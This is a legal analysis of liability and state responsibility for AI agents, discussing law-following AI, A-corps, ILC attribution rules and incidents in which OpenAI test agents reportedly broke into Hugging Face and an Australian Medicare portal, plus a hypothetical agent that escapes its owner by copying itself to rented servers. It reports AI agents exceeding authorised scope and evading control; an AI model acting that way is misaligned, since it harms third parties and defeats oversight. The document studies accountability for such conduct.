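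Finding the right company to punish would not always prevent harm. Arbel and colleagues describe a legal system in which, if a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage, only Walmart could face punishment. Walmart could rarely predict such killings, but the employee could choose not to commit them. They argue that companies will often be in Walmart's position with AI agents, because supervising every decision could cost more than delegation saves. The comparison assumes that an AI agent would respond to the threat of a penalty, which critics dispute.

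Strict liability would compensate some of these victims. But a company that had already taken every sensible precaution could prevent further accidents only by using fewer AI agents. Strict liability also would not help when the victim cannot find the company or the company is bankrupt.

### Companies, ships and the Roman master's fund

Companies are the most familiar precedent. *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026) explains that legal personality limited risk and allowed guilds, religious bodies and later trading companies to outlive their members. It also gave creditors one defendant to sue instead of hundreds of shareholders. In 1909 the US Supreme Court upheld the criminal conviction of a railway company whose managers had paid illegal rebates. The company objected that a fine would punish innocent shareholders, but the judges thought the law could not control such conduct effectively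 if companies were immune.

Chesterman thinks the analogy with AI fails because a company is a group of people, and a court can trace its decisions to some of them. The railway was guilty because of what its managers knew and did. Even the people who built an AI agent may not understand its decisions.

Ships are a closer match, since a ship is an object. In an action *in rem* (against a thing), a court seizes the ship itself, and the owner must provide security to get it back or risk a forced sale. This protected creditors, since the owner might be on another continent and the ship might sail the next morning. American courts went further and treated the ship as the wrongdoer. In 1844 the Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of the brig *Malek Adhel* because its captain had attacked other vessels, although the owners were innocent. In 1868 it held the steamship *China* liable for a collision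 that was the fault of a pilot New York law required the ship to take.

The *China* is therefore a real example of liability where the owner was not to blame. But the owner still bore the loss, and other courts have been less willing to treat ships as defendants. In 1997 the House of Lords dismissed the idea as a fiction and held that the owners were the real parties.

The third precedent comes from Roman law, which treated enslaved people as property. They could own nothing, and a creditor could not sue them. But a master could let a slave trade with a fund called a *peculium*, which legally remained the master's. If the slave owed a debt from a deal, the creditor could sue the master for up to the value of the fund, plus anything the master had gained from the deal. A master who had authorised the deal owed the full amount. The arrangement let slaves do business without putting the master's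 whole estate at risk. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, whom Chesterman cites, calls it a sort of "proto-limited liability company".

The fund covered trading debts, but if a slave injured someone or damaged property, a different rule made the master pay or hand over the slave. Chesterman also doubts that abandoned slave law gives strong support to any argument, particularly as legislatures can already create limited funds through company law. In all three precedents, courts had something to seize because people had put property into the company, the ship or the fund.

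### Duties without rights: law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving AI agents legal duties but no rights. It argues that an entity with duties, which it calls a "legal actor", need not be a legal person. The law already separates rights from duties, since a small child has rights but few duties. The paper acknowledges that the main historical example of duties without rights is slavery, and rejects it as a model. It argues that AI agents can owe duties because they can read a law, reason about it and change their behaviour. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could tell that someone was about to commit murder with it and retract its blade, the law could reasonably require it to do so.

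A law-following AI agent would carry out its user's instructions but refuse to break the law for them. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would be bad for the user. Developers would train the law-following agent to look up and apply the relevant law, and to consult a lawyer in hard cases, rather than write each statute into the software as a fixed rule. The priority would be core criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, and the agent would not have to follow every minor regulation. These core laws would matter most when AI agents replace government officials, because an official can refuse or report an illegal order, and a government staffed by henchmen would lose that protection.

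Duties would also fix the analogy between AI agents and employees, which fails now because courts do not treat software as capable of committing a wrong. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives the example of a founder who runs a start-up with a team of unsupervised AI agents, one of which may have infringed other inventors' rights while designing a prototype. If that agent had a duty and breached it, a court could hold the founder liable. But a legislature could get the same result more simply. A Rhode Island bill that O'Keefe and colleagues cite would make developers strictly liable for certain injuries if their model did something that would be a tort in an adult human of sound mind. Courts would judge the software's conduct by a human standard, and the software would not need any duties of its own.

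O'Keefe and colleagues propose outside checks in addition to an AI agent's own judgement. They want governments to test AI agents before deploying them in sensitive official roles, and to reject those that score too low. They are less sure about requiring tests before private use, because this could slow innovation and restrict personal liberty. Private developers might instead have to publish which laws their AI agents follow and how reliably. After a violation, courts could make developers or users pay, or let people cancel contracts that a law-breaking AI agent had tricked them into. Government AI agents could refuse to deal with AI agents that lacked a certificate of good behaviour. Suing afterwards would not be enough, because violations may be hard to detect, companies may be unable to pay, and governments are often immune from suit.

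When the law is unclear, an AI agent could follow its own best reading, but it might act on a radically unorthodox legal theory. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide, with limits on what it may consider. For example, it could not count on bribing the judge or hiding the evidence. But some rules that bind governments rarely come before a court, which leaves little to predict. Another danger is that if many AI agents follow the same rulings, one judge could change the behaviour of all of them at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

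The Perplexity litigation shows how uncertain a prediction about the law can be. In the spring of 2026, a cautious AI agent would probably have refused to shop on Amazon against the company's wishes, but by August the appeal court had cancelled the order against Perplexity. The appeal judges also read the anti-hacking law as covering only people, so an AI agent that asked whether it could personally violate that law would find it could not. A useful duty would have to require the agent to ask whether the act would be illegal for a human.

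Even that may not be enough. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some conduct is harmless when people do it but damaging at an AI system's speed or scale. For example, large numbers of AI agents might learn to get around rules designed to stop humans from manipulating financial markets.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) makes a more technical criticism. It argues that regulation by design works well for ordinary code, which does what its rules specify, but that developers train advanced AI systems and cannot reduce their behaviour to fixed rules. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that AI agents will not follow the law by default, and present their proposal partly as a research programme. The Hugging Face case raises a simpler problem. OpenAI had deliberately made those agents less likely to refuse hacking tasks, so a legal duty on the software would have changed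 little unless the law also stopped the company from training it to act against that duty.

### Treaty-following AI

*Treaty-Following AI* applies the idea to states. Governments would agree on a treaty and then deploy AI agents built to refuse any action that would breach it. As with law-following AI, the agent itself would check its conduct against the law. The proposal explicitly does not place legal duties on AI agents, and it treats legal personhood for them as unnecessary. The duties would stay with the states.

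The proposal is meant to make governments' promises to each other easier to believe. A government that promises in a treaty not to attack another country's infrastructure with AI agents cannot easily prove that it is complying without opening its networks to inspectors. An AI agent that was loyal to its government but not constrained by law might also breach the treaty without being ordered to, and other governments would probably assume that it had been ordered to.

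Before acting, a treaty-following AI agent would look for provisions that its plan might breach and consider the plausible readings of them. If doubt remained, it could check other international law or the rulings of a body set up under the treaty. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse to act if that chance was above an acceptable level, which the treaty could define. To save computing power, it might do the full analysis only in doubtful cases, as people consult a lawyer only occasionally.

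The governments could test one another's AI agents on many cases until they were satisfied with the answers, but they would also need proof that the agents they had tested were the ones in use. Reading an agent's written reasoning is not a reliable substitute for testing. *Treaty-Following AI* describes experiments by Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis in which AI models correctly explained how to establish a rule of customary law but did not follow that method themselves. They relied on sources such as reports by non-profit groups instead of evidence of state practice. Results were more encouraging at a 2025 student moot court competition, where judges gave anonymously submitted AI-written arguments average to superior scores, though they found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation.

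Unclear treaty terms could cause trouble even if every AI agent worked as intended. Developers often train AI models on human approval, which can teach the models to say what people want to hear. Each government's AI agents might therefore favour that government's reading of the treaty. The parties could apply the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation or write more specific ones, with human experts having the final say. They would also need to specify which AI agents the treaty covered. Otherwise a sophisticated agent might conclude that it could ignore the treaty because treaties bind only states.

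Under the proposal, an AI agent's breach would ideally count as an act of the state that deployed it. One theory is that the agent would be an organ of that state. The proposal does not address AI agents deployed by private companies, so it would not have covered either of OpenAI's intrusions.

### Giving AI agents property or personhood

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots, under which the most sophisticated might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. In 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the Commission did not propose it. In 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

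Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein revived the case for property with a different argument. They proposed letting AI systems own things, make contracts and sue, so that the systems would have more to gain from cooperating with people than from fighting them. With Yonathan Arbel, they now propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI agents would run but which would own property and appear in court like any other company. American company law would have to change, since Delaware, for example, requires directors to be human.

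Identifiable humans would have to own each A-corp. The owners would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and the manager could pass limited permissions to other AI agents. An act would bind the A-corp only if it carried the certificate, so anyone harmed could trace the act to the owners, who could be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Arbel and colleagues call this "thin" identity, because it connects an act to a human.

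They also want "thick" identity, which picks out a stable AI actor that has consistent goals and can respond to penalties. Copies and short-lived helpers make this difficult. Their solution relies on AI agents needing money and computing power for almost any goal. An AI manager would avoid giving power to AI agents that might waste the A-corp's money or expose it to lawsuits. Badly managed A-corps would run out of resources and close, and the survivors would behave more like coherent firms.

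This is a prediction from economic theory, and nobody has run such a company long enough to test it. It also mostly leaves out the people whom failing A-corps harm before they close. Arbel and colleagues think too few people would adopt the form voluntarily, so legislators would have to require it. The law professor Lynn LoPucki, whom they cite, has instead argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, because he expected criminals to be their main users.

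### Who would really pay?

Chesterman worries that companies would use electronic persons to avoid liability. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which would own nothing. Company law already has this problem when owners put their business in a company with no assets, and courts sometimes ignore the company and make the owners pay.

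O'Keefe and colleagues reply that they would add duties for AI agents without removing any from developers, who would have to ensure that their AI agents follow the law. This answers the objection fairly well for law-following AI, but less well for the A-corp, whose owners might escape liability whenever they could not reasonably have prevented the harm. The victim would then depend on the A-corp's assets for compensation.

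A legislature could require a minimum fund or insurance, but a human or a company would still have to provide the initial money. Chesterman recommends requiring financial security for potential harm without creating a new legal person. Requiring developers and operators to carry insurance would pay victims just as well, so the argument for giving AI agents property depends mainly on whether owning it would improve their behaviour.

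That leads to the objection that an AI agent cannot be punished, because a program cannot go to prison or feel ashamed. Arbel and colleagues reply that a penalty need not hurt, as long as it makes the AI agent's goal harder to reach. To be deterred, the AI agent must predict the penalty, give weight to later goals and still exist when the penalty arrives. A long-running A-corp might meet these conditions. The agent in the Medicare case had a single research question, and OpenAI notified Australia almost three months after the intrusion, so fining the agent would presumably have deterred nothing. A fine on OpenAI, however, might change how it runs the next test.

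### The objection to "rogue" agents

In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to describing AI agents as independent wrongdoers at all. They argue that words like "rogue" help a company present its own failures as an unforeseeable event. In their account, OpenAI staff saw warning signs on 26 May 2026, decided after an alert in late June that they did not have to stop the test, and resumed the work on 7 July after another alert and partial fixes. The Hugging Face intrusion began three days later. OpenAI was still finding one of the models running on 29 July.

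On these facts, an investigator would do better to start with what OpenAI's managers knew and decided than with the agents' goals. California has already taken this approach. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI on 16 November.

Nguyen and colleagues also claim more broadly that a model's outputs never reflect any intent or knowledge of its own. Their timeline cannot establish this, and the case against OpenAI does not depend on it. A supporter of duties for AI agents can accept everything they say about OpenAI's decisions. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that calling an AI agent an actor more accurately describes what its developer does, which is create and direct a new kind of actor. Even so, a company's lawyers would probably benefit from having a second wrongdoer in the case, especially one that could not testify against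 the company.

### An AI agent with no owner

The argument about corporate decisions does not help if there is no company. Lopez, who runs the AI Rights Institute, describes a hypothetical AI agent called Lucy. It starts in a laboratory or on a teenager's laptop, then creates a digital wallet that only it controls and copies itself to a rented server. Nobody can work out where it came from.

Lopez wrote on 25 November 2026 that no such AI agent "has yet been documented", though no current technology would prevent one. Lopez advocates AI rights and so has little reason to play down such cases, which makes the statement more credible, but an AI agent that hid well would also be undocumented. OpenAI's agents are not examples, because they had an owner throughout.

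An AI agent might also lose its owner if the owner died, or if a company closed without switching it off. Whoever launched it might still be liable for carelessness, but that would help only if someone could find them and they had money to pay. If not, the proposals for duties and property do not obviously help. Lucy would obey the law only if somebody had built it to do so. It could not legally run an A-corp, because an A-corp must have human owners.

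The law of ships may be more useful here, since a court can seize an abandoned ship without finding its owner. A court could order a hosting company to shut down Lucy's server, and might be able to freeze Lucy's money if a bank or exchange held it. The court would have more trouble with a wallet that only Lucy controlled, or with copies of Lucy on servers in other countries.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registry that would accept only AI agents with a clear owner. Each would carry a credential that expired unless renewed, and an AI agent that lost contact with its owner would lose its authority. Banks, websites and other services in the scheme would then refuse to deal with it. The scheme would not compensate anyone the AI agent had already harmed, and Lucy could still use services outside it. The paper leaves open whether the law should ever recognise such an AI agent as a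 person.

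## Whether a state answers for what an AI agent does

A victim might learn from a registry who owns an AI agent. If the owner is a private company abroad, the victim's government may also want to hold that company's home state responsible. The government would have to rely on the general law of state responsibility, unless the two states had agreed on a special rule like Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. Lawyers usually start with the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of 59 articles. States have never turned them into a treaty, but international courts treat the main rules on attribution as customary law.

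A state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Neither intent nor damage is required unless the obligation itself includes it. Genocide, for example, requires an intent to destroy a group. Australia could therefore win a case over the Medicare portal even if the agent did little harm and nobody meant it to break in, but it would have to connect the intrusion, or a failure to prevent it, to the United States.

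### The rules on attribution

Under the articles, a state answers for the conduct of people and bodies that belong to it or use its powers. It answers for what private citizens and companies do only in a few situations.

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state. Organs include ministries, courts, armed forces and local councils, and the official's rank does not matter. Article 5 extends this to bodies outside the government that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. If a railway company has police powers, an arrest by its officers is an act of the state, but selling tickets is not.

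Under Article 7, a state is responsible for what its officials do in their official role, even when they disobey orders. In 1929 a claims commission held Mexico responsible for the death of a French national named Caire. Two Mexican officers had tried to extort money from him, taken him to a barracks and shot him. No superior had authorised this, but the officers had used their official position to do it. The rule covers state organs and the bodies described in Article 5, but not private people who work for a government in other ways.

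Under Article 8, the conduct of private people is an act of the state if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. The international lawyer Kubo Mačák reads instructions, direction and control as three separate standards, so a claimant who can prove instructions does not also have to prove control.

Finally, under Article 11 a state becomes responsible for private conduct if it later accepts that conduct as its own. Praise alone is not usually enough. In November 1979 militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The International Court of Justice did not treat the seizure as an act of Iran, but it did treat the occupation as Iran's act from the time Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities approved it and decided to continue it. Before then, Iran was responsible for its authorities' failure to protect the embassy.

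### How much control is enough

In the 1980s the United States paid, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua asked the International Court of Justice to hold the United States responsible for everything the contras did, including abuses against civilians. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the Court held the United States responsible for its own acts, such as laying mines in Nicaraguan ports, and for its support for the contras. It did not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States, because the contras could have committed them without American control, however much they depended on American money. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place.

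The UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected this test in 1999, in the prosecution of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. The judges had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on the Bosnian Serb army's links with the government in Belgrade. They held that overall control is enough for an organised armed group. A state has overall control if it finances and equips the group and helps plan and supervise its military operations. Nobody has to prove that the state ordered a particular attack.

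Bosnia relied on the looser test when it sued Serbia over the massacre at Srebrenica in July 1995, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys. In its 2007 *Bosnian Genocide* judgment, the International Court of Justice applied the effective control test instead. It accepted that overall control might be suitable for deciding whether a war is international, but thought it would make states responsible for too much conduct that was not theirs. The Court also found that the Bosnian Serb army did not depend on Belgrade so completely that it amounted to a Serbian organ. It therefore did not attribute the massacre to Serbia.

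Serbia was still responsible for failing to prevent the genocide, because it had influence over the people who committed it and did not use that influence. The duty to prevent genocide came from the Genocide Convention, so a claimant in another kind of case would need to find a similar duty elsewhere.

The effective control test is defensible in principle, because a government should not normally have to answer for a decision it didn't make, but in practice it also rewards governments that fund violent groups and avoid asking about details.

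### Hackers who work with states

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies Article 8 to hackers and adopts the effective control test. According to the manual, a state that only gives hackers malware is not responsible for the attacks they carry out with it, though supplying the malware may itself be unlawful. If the state tells the hackers which system to attack, the attack is attributable to the state.

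A single break-in can include both kinds of conduct. In 2017 the US Justice Department charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, and two criminal hackers over the theft of data on at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. According to the indictment, the officers directed and paid the hackers to collect information for the FSB. One hacker, Alexsey Belan, also searched the accounts for credit card and gift card numbers. If the charges are right, the spying is attributable to Russia because the hackers acted on instructions. Belan's search for card numbers probably isn't, because he was working for himself. No international court has considered the case, and the United States prosecuted the individuals, as it usually does.

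AI agents could make the choice between effective and overall control more important. Suppose an intelligence service finances a group of hackers and helps plan and supervise its work, and the group then releases AI agents that choose their own targets. One of them breaks into a hospital's network. Nobody in the group controlled that intrusion, so it is hard to see how the service could have controlled it through them. A court might still find effective control by treating the whole campaign as the operation, but that would weaken the requirement that the state control the specific operation. Under the overall control test, the service's part in planning and supervising the group's work would probably be enough.

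### An AI agent run by a military

Most of these difficulties disappear when a state's own armed forces run the AI agent. For example, an army's cyber unit might tell an agent to map an enemy's networks and stay out of neutral countries, but the agent might enter the network of a neutral neighbour's health ministry anyway. The unit is a state organ, so its operation is an act of the state, and under Article 7 the state cannot escape responsibility by showing that the agent ignored an order. It also doesn't matter that a private company developed the agent, because the army operated and used it. The neighbour would still have to show that entering the ministry's network breached an obligation.

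States already answer for machines that do something nobody intended. If a missile's guidance system fails and the missile lands in the wrong country, the government that fired it is still responsible. Nobody steered the satellite Cosmos 954 towards Canada, but the Soviet Union accepted that the debris was its own.

### Does attribution require a human act?

In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin agrees that states are responsible for the AI systems their militaries use, but concludes that this responsibility requires a human act or omission that helped cause the breach. The 2001 articles refer only to the conduct of human beings, alone or in groups. The conduct of an operator who formally supervises an AI system but has no real chance to influence it may not meet this requirement.

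Boutin therefore looks for the people whose decisions did affect the outcome. If a soldier uses image recognition only to supplement their own eyesight, the soldier's conduct is enough. An automatic air defence system may fire before its operator can react, so the relevant decisions are to switch it on and to set the limits within which it can fire. Many systems fall between these two, such as software that recommends targets too quickly for the person approving them to check properly. Boutin would then often rely on the officials who adopted the system, because they had time to investigate its weaknesses. Soldiers, commanders and defence officials are all part of state organs, so Boutin finds no "responsibility gap" for states.

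Under this approach, a state can also be held responsible before anyone uses the system. A protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether using a new weapon would break international law. Boutin argues that a government buying military AI must ask the supplier how the system works and test it, and cannot use commercial secrecy as an excuse.

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, likewise attributes the effects of today's autonomous weapons to the state through the commander who authorises their use. For future weapons that are fully autonomous, meaning they could change their own rules of operation beyond a predetermined framework, Pacholska proposes that states answer directly for the weapons' conduct, as if the weapons were state organs.

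In Pacholska's example, civilians carrying machetes for protection flee an attack on their village and approach a military base in the dark. In the first version, sentries wrongly confirm that the group is hostile, and the commander authorises the base's defence system to fire. In the second, the system fires by itself. Boutin would then have to connect the deaths to an earlier decision to install or activate the system, whereas if the system counted as an organ of the state, the shooting itself would be the state's act. A court would still have to decide separately whether mistakenly attacking civilians breaches the law of armed conflict, which is disputed.

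Boutin considers a similar solution for highly autonomous systems. A lawyer could argue that such a system acts under the state's instructions or control within the meaning of Article 8, and perhaps that Article 7 applies when it departs from its orders. Boutin is reluctant to accept this reading because it would treat software as an independent agent and might encourage people to give it legal personality. This worry seems exaggerated for state organs. An army regiment need not be a legal person for its conduct to be an act of the state, so a court could treat an AI agent as part of the regiment without giving it any rights.

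*Treaty-Following AI* would reach much the same result through an "evolutive reading" of the 2001 articles, which lets their meaning develop over time. The International Court of Justice interpreted the treaty term "comercio" this way in the San Juan River case. But the articles are not a treaty, so a claimant would have to show that customary law now covers AI agents, or that it always covered whatever tools a state's organs use.

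Pacholska also mentions a few scholars who think that a fully autonomous machine's conduct could not be attributed to a state unless the state had direct and effective control over the machine. This is hard to accept for a state's own weapons, because the effective control test is meant for groups outside the state, such as the contras. Applying it to a state's own equipment would reward governments for buying weapons they could not control. The Commission referred to human beings because a state is an abstraction and needs people to act for it, which does not mean the Commission intended to exempt machines.

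For now, Boutin's approach is the safest for a claimant because it requires no new law. It would be weakest where officials tested an AI agent carefully but could not have foreseen what it later did. Boutin accepts that the link to human conduct might then be too weak. Pacholska's proposal would still make the state responsible for the act, but courts and governments have not yet adopted it.

### An AI agent run by a contractor

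An intelligence service might hire a company to run AI agents for it. Article 5 would apply if a statute gave the company public powers, such as searching travellers' phones at the border, and the AI agent was exercising them. An ordinary government contract does not confer such powers. For example, OpenAI won a US Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, but that doesn't make its other work an act of the United States. Similarly, a railway's ticket sales are not acts of the state just because the railway has police powers.

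Most contractors would therefore come under Article 8. If the service tells the company to break into a foreign ministry's server and the company's AI agent does so, the break-in is attributable to the state. The case is harder if the service asks for a report based on public sources and the agent breaks in to find better ones. A state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally accept the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. A tribunal would consider whether the break-in was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it.

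That distinction works reasonably well for people, who usually know that a request for a report is not permission to commit a crime. An AI agent may treat a blocked website as an obstacle to get around in finishing the report. The articles contain no rule that a government accepts this risk by knowingly hiring the company, though a claimant could argue that it does. The claimant would do better to prove that officials had effective control of the operation, because the state would then be responsible even if the contractor or its software ignored particular instructions.

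Whether the state is responsible can depend on who runs the software. If a ministry official gives the same AI agent the same request, Articles 4 and 7 make the break-in an act of the state, but if a contractor does it, the state may escape responsibility. Governments therefore have a legal reason to outsource work in which an AI agent might misbehave.

### An AI agent run by a private laboratory

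When a private laboratory runs an AI agent for its own purposes, attributing the agent's conduct to a state is nearly impossible. The laboratory is not a state organ, exercises no governmental authority and has no instructions from officials. Regulating or licensing a company does not count as controlling its operations under Article 8. Even state ownership is normally not enough, unless the government uses its ownership to make the company do the act in question. The contras depended on the United States far more than any large American AI company does, and their conduct was still not attributed to it.

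This leaves Article 11, which covers conduct that a state adopts as its own. Suppose a company's AI agent copied confidential files from a foreign government, and the company's home government found out. If that government took over the files, defended the intrusion as its own and told the company to carry on, it would probably have adopted the conduct. A government could avoid responsibility simply by not doing this.

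*Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, states that the actions of AI agents "are not directly attributable to a state". This is right for a private laboratory's agents, but too broad if it includes agents run by soldiers or civil servants. The article adds that states arguably have a duty to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. When a private laboratory runs the agent, a claim that the state breached this duty is usually the only realistic one against it.

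### Was there a breach in the Medicare case?

The simplest obligation for Australia to invoke would be the duty to respect its sovereignty, but governments disagree about whether entry without permission is enough to breach that duty.

Australia could add that the portal belongs to its public health system. Just Security includes health care among the inherently governmental functions that international law protects. But there is no sign that the agent interrupted anyone's care, or even the statistics service. Information Age reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, another government body, before it turned to Medicare. A failed attempt would be a weak basis for a claim even under a strict view of sovereignty.

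Australia also carries out cyber operations abroad, through its electronic intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate. If Australia claimed that mere entry is unlawful, other governments could cite that claim against it.

All this assumes that the intruder was a state. The duty to respect another country's sovereignty binds states, not companies, so the intrusion breaches that duty only if it is attributable to the United States.

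### Was the intrusion attributable to the United States?

OpenAI is a private company, so Article 4 does not apply. Article 5 does not either, because researching what governments spend on medicines is not an exercise of American governmental authority. Article 7 would prevent the United States from using the agent's disobedience as a defense only if the agent belonged to a state organ or to a body with public powers.

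Under Article 8, Australia would need evidence that American officials had instructed or directed OpenAI, or controlled the operation, and none is known. The looser test from the *Tadić* case would not help, because there is no evidence that American officials planned or supervised OpenAI's research.

Cory Alpert, writing for the Lowy Institute, points out that the White House promotes American AI to allies as "trusted technology". That promotion might embarrass the United States politically, but a state does not adopt everything an industry's products do by promoting them. Article 11 does not apply because Washington has not publicly accepted the intrusion as its own.

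Small changes to the facts could produce a different answer. If American trade negotiators had asked OpenAI for a report on Australian medicine prices and OpenAI's agent had broken into the portal, the United States could have argued that it had given a lawful instruction and had not accepted the risk of a break-in. But if one of the negotiators had run the agent, the intrusion would have been an act of the United States.

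### Did the United States fail in due diligence?

Australia could instead complain about what American officials failed to do. Their omissions are attributable to the United States under Article 4, so it would not matter that OpenAI is private. This argument assumes a general duty of due diligence in cyberspace, which the United States denies exists.

Australia would first have to show that the United States knew, or should have known, about the danger. In the Corfu Channel case, Albania must have known that there were mines in its waters. Even OpenAI did not document the Medicare portal intrusion until almost two months later, and nothing suggests that American officials knew of it at the time. They also could not have learned of the danger from the Hugging Face incident, which happened about three weeks after the intrusion. If a similar agent entered another country's systems now, the United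 States would find it harder to say that nobody could have expected it.

A broader argument is that the United States should have regulated AI laboratories before anything went wrong. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that a treaty duty to prevent pollution required a state to adopt suitable rules and enforce them. By analogy, Australia could argue that the United States should have required laboratories to contain their agents during research and report intrusions quickly. According to Just Security, however, states are usually responsible for foreseeable harm, and an AI agent's actions may be hard to predict. Australia would have to show that intrusions of this general kind were foreseeable, even if this one was not.

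The small amount of harm is another obstacle to the due diligence claim, because the Tallinn experts' version of the duty covers only operations with serious consequences. A direct claim would have been stronger on this point, since on a strict view of sovereignty the entry alone could be a breach.

Due diligence can also include what a state does after the harm is done. In 1923 gunmen in Greece murdered Enrico Tellini, an Italian general who was helping to mark the Greek-Albanian border. A commission of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected reasonable measures to prevent it or to catch and try the criminals. If Australia asked American authorities for help with an investigation and they refused without a good reason, Australia might have a better complaint about the refusal than about the intrusion itself. American authorities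 have taken some action over OpenAI's conduct. California sued the company in November, after the Hugging Face incident, and under Article 4 California's acts count as acts of the United States.

A delay by OpenAI is not automatically a failure by the United States. OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for public tip-offs on 10 September, and Services Australia first noticed it almost 36 hours later. Information Age found that the warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator. The United States could reply that the Australian government was also slow to pass on the information, although that would not excuse OpenAI's delay in the months before it sent the warning.

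### Has Australia made a claim?

Australia does not appear to have made a claim against the United States over the hack of its Medicare portal, and no other state appears to have made such a claim over a private company's AI agent. *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says* (Combs, 2026) reports the prime minister's threat against the company. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that he also criticised OpenAI's response.

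This is unsurprising, given how weak the legal case is. Australia can pursue OpenAI under Australian law without proving anything about the US government, and Alpert expects Australia's alliance with the United States to influence how it responds. A claim between governments would have one advantage. Besides making amends, a state responsible for wrongful conduct must, as Boutin notes, stop it and offer suitable guarantees that it won't happen again. In such a claim, Australia could have asked for stricter American rules on testing AI agents. It can still ask for them diplomatically, but the United States would be free to refuse.

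### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, disclosed that hackers had used Claude in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. China denied involvement. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but people chose the targets and made the most important decisions during the campaign.

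This campaign was far more automated than most hacking, but it raises familiar legal questions. If the hackers were Chinese intelligence officers, the campaign was an act of China under Article 4. If they were private hackers acting on officials' instructions, it was an act of China under Article 8. In both cases Claude was a tool, and China could not avoid responsibility because software had carried out most of the hacking. The campaign would not be attributable to the United States merely because an American company had developed Claude.

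Anthropic's phrase "state-sponsored" can describe anything from direct orders to financial help, so it does not establish whether China is legally responsible. Under the *Nicaragua* judgment, a state is not responsible for a group's acts merely because it gave the group money and equipment. A government accusing China would need evidence of who the hackers were, or of what officials had told them to do.

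A state bringing a claim would also have to show that China had breached an obligation. Most governments spy, and international law has no general ban on peacetime espionage, although the way a state does it can be unlawful. If a government agency was among the targets, its state might have a sovereignty claim, but that would face the same disagreement as Australia's. If the targets were private companies, their state would find a breach harder to establish, unless it held that any unauthorised entry by another state into computers on its territory is a breach.

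## Whether rules about intent and knowledge can cover software

Serious crimes usually require proof of what the accused intended or knew, which lawyers call *mens rea* (a guilty mind), whereas a state can breach many of its international obligations without meaning to. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1881 that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". Some civil rules also depend on a state of mind. Fraud, for example, generally requires a false statement that the speaker knew was false or did not believe.

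The Model Penal Code, a draft that many American states have partly copied, ranks the four usual states of mind. People act purposely if they aim to cause the result, and knowingly if they are practically certain of it. They are reckless if they consciously ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they should have noticed such a risk but did not.

Rules about intent and knowledge are the hardest to extend to AI agents. Lawyers could extend the ban on force to computers by comparing the effects of a cyber operation with those of a bomb. That method doesn't work for a rule about intent, because two break-ins with identical effects may differ only in what somebody meant to do. People disagree about whether software can intend anything, and criminal courts in many countries aren't allowed to stretch a statute against the accused. eNCA quotes Matthew Tokson as saying that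 the law has not yet had to deal with a state of mind formed in anything nonhuman.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The basic offence in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030(a)(2), requires a prosecutor to prove that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information from a "protected computer". Most of these elements are easy to prove in the Hugging Face case. Almost any computer connected to the internet is protected. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems to get information, without the company's authorisation, and carried out about 17,000 actions there in under two days.

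The Act applies to "whoever" does these things. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit read that word as referring to a person and treated the AI assistant as a tool. A company counts as a person, so a court could find that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's systems through its AI agents.

The difficult element is "intentionally". OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to break into only the targets inside the test, which OpenAI was entitled to attack. Nobody is known to have wanted them to enter Hugging Face. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in this offence because it did not want to punish people who got into someone else's files by mistake.

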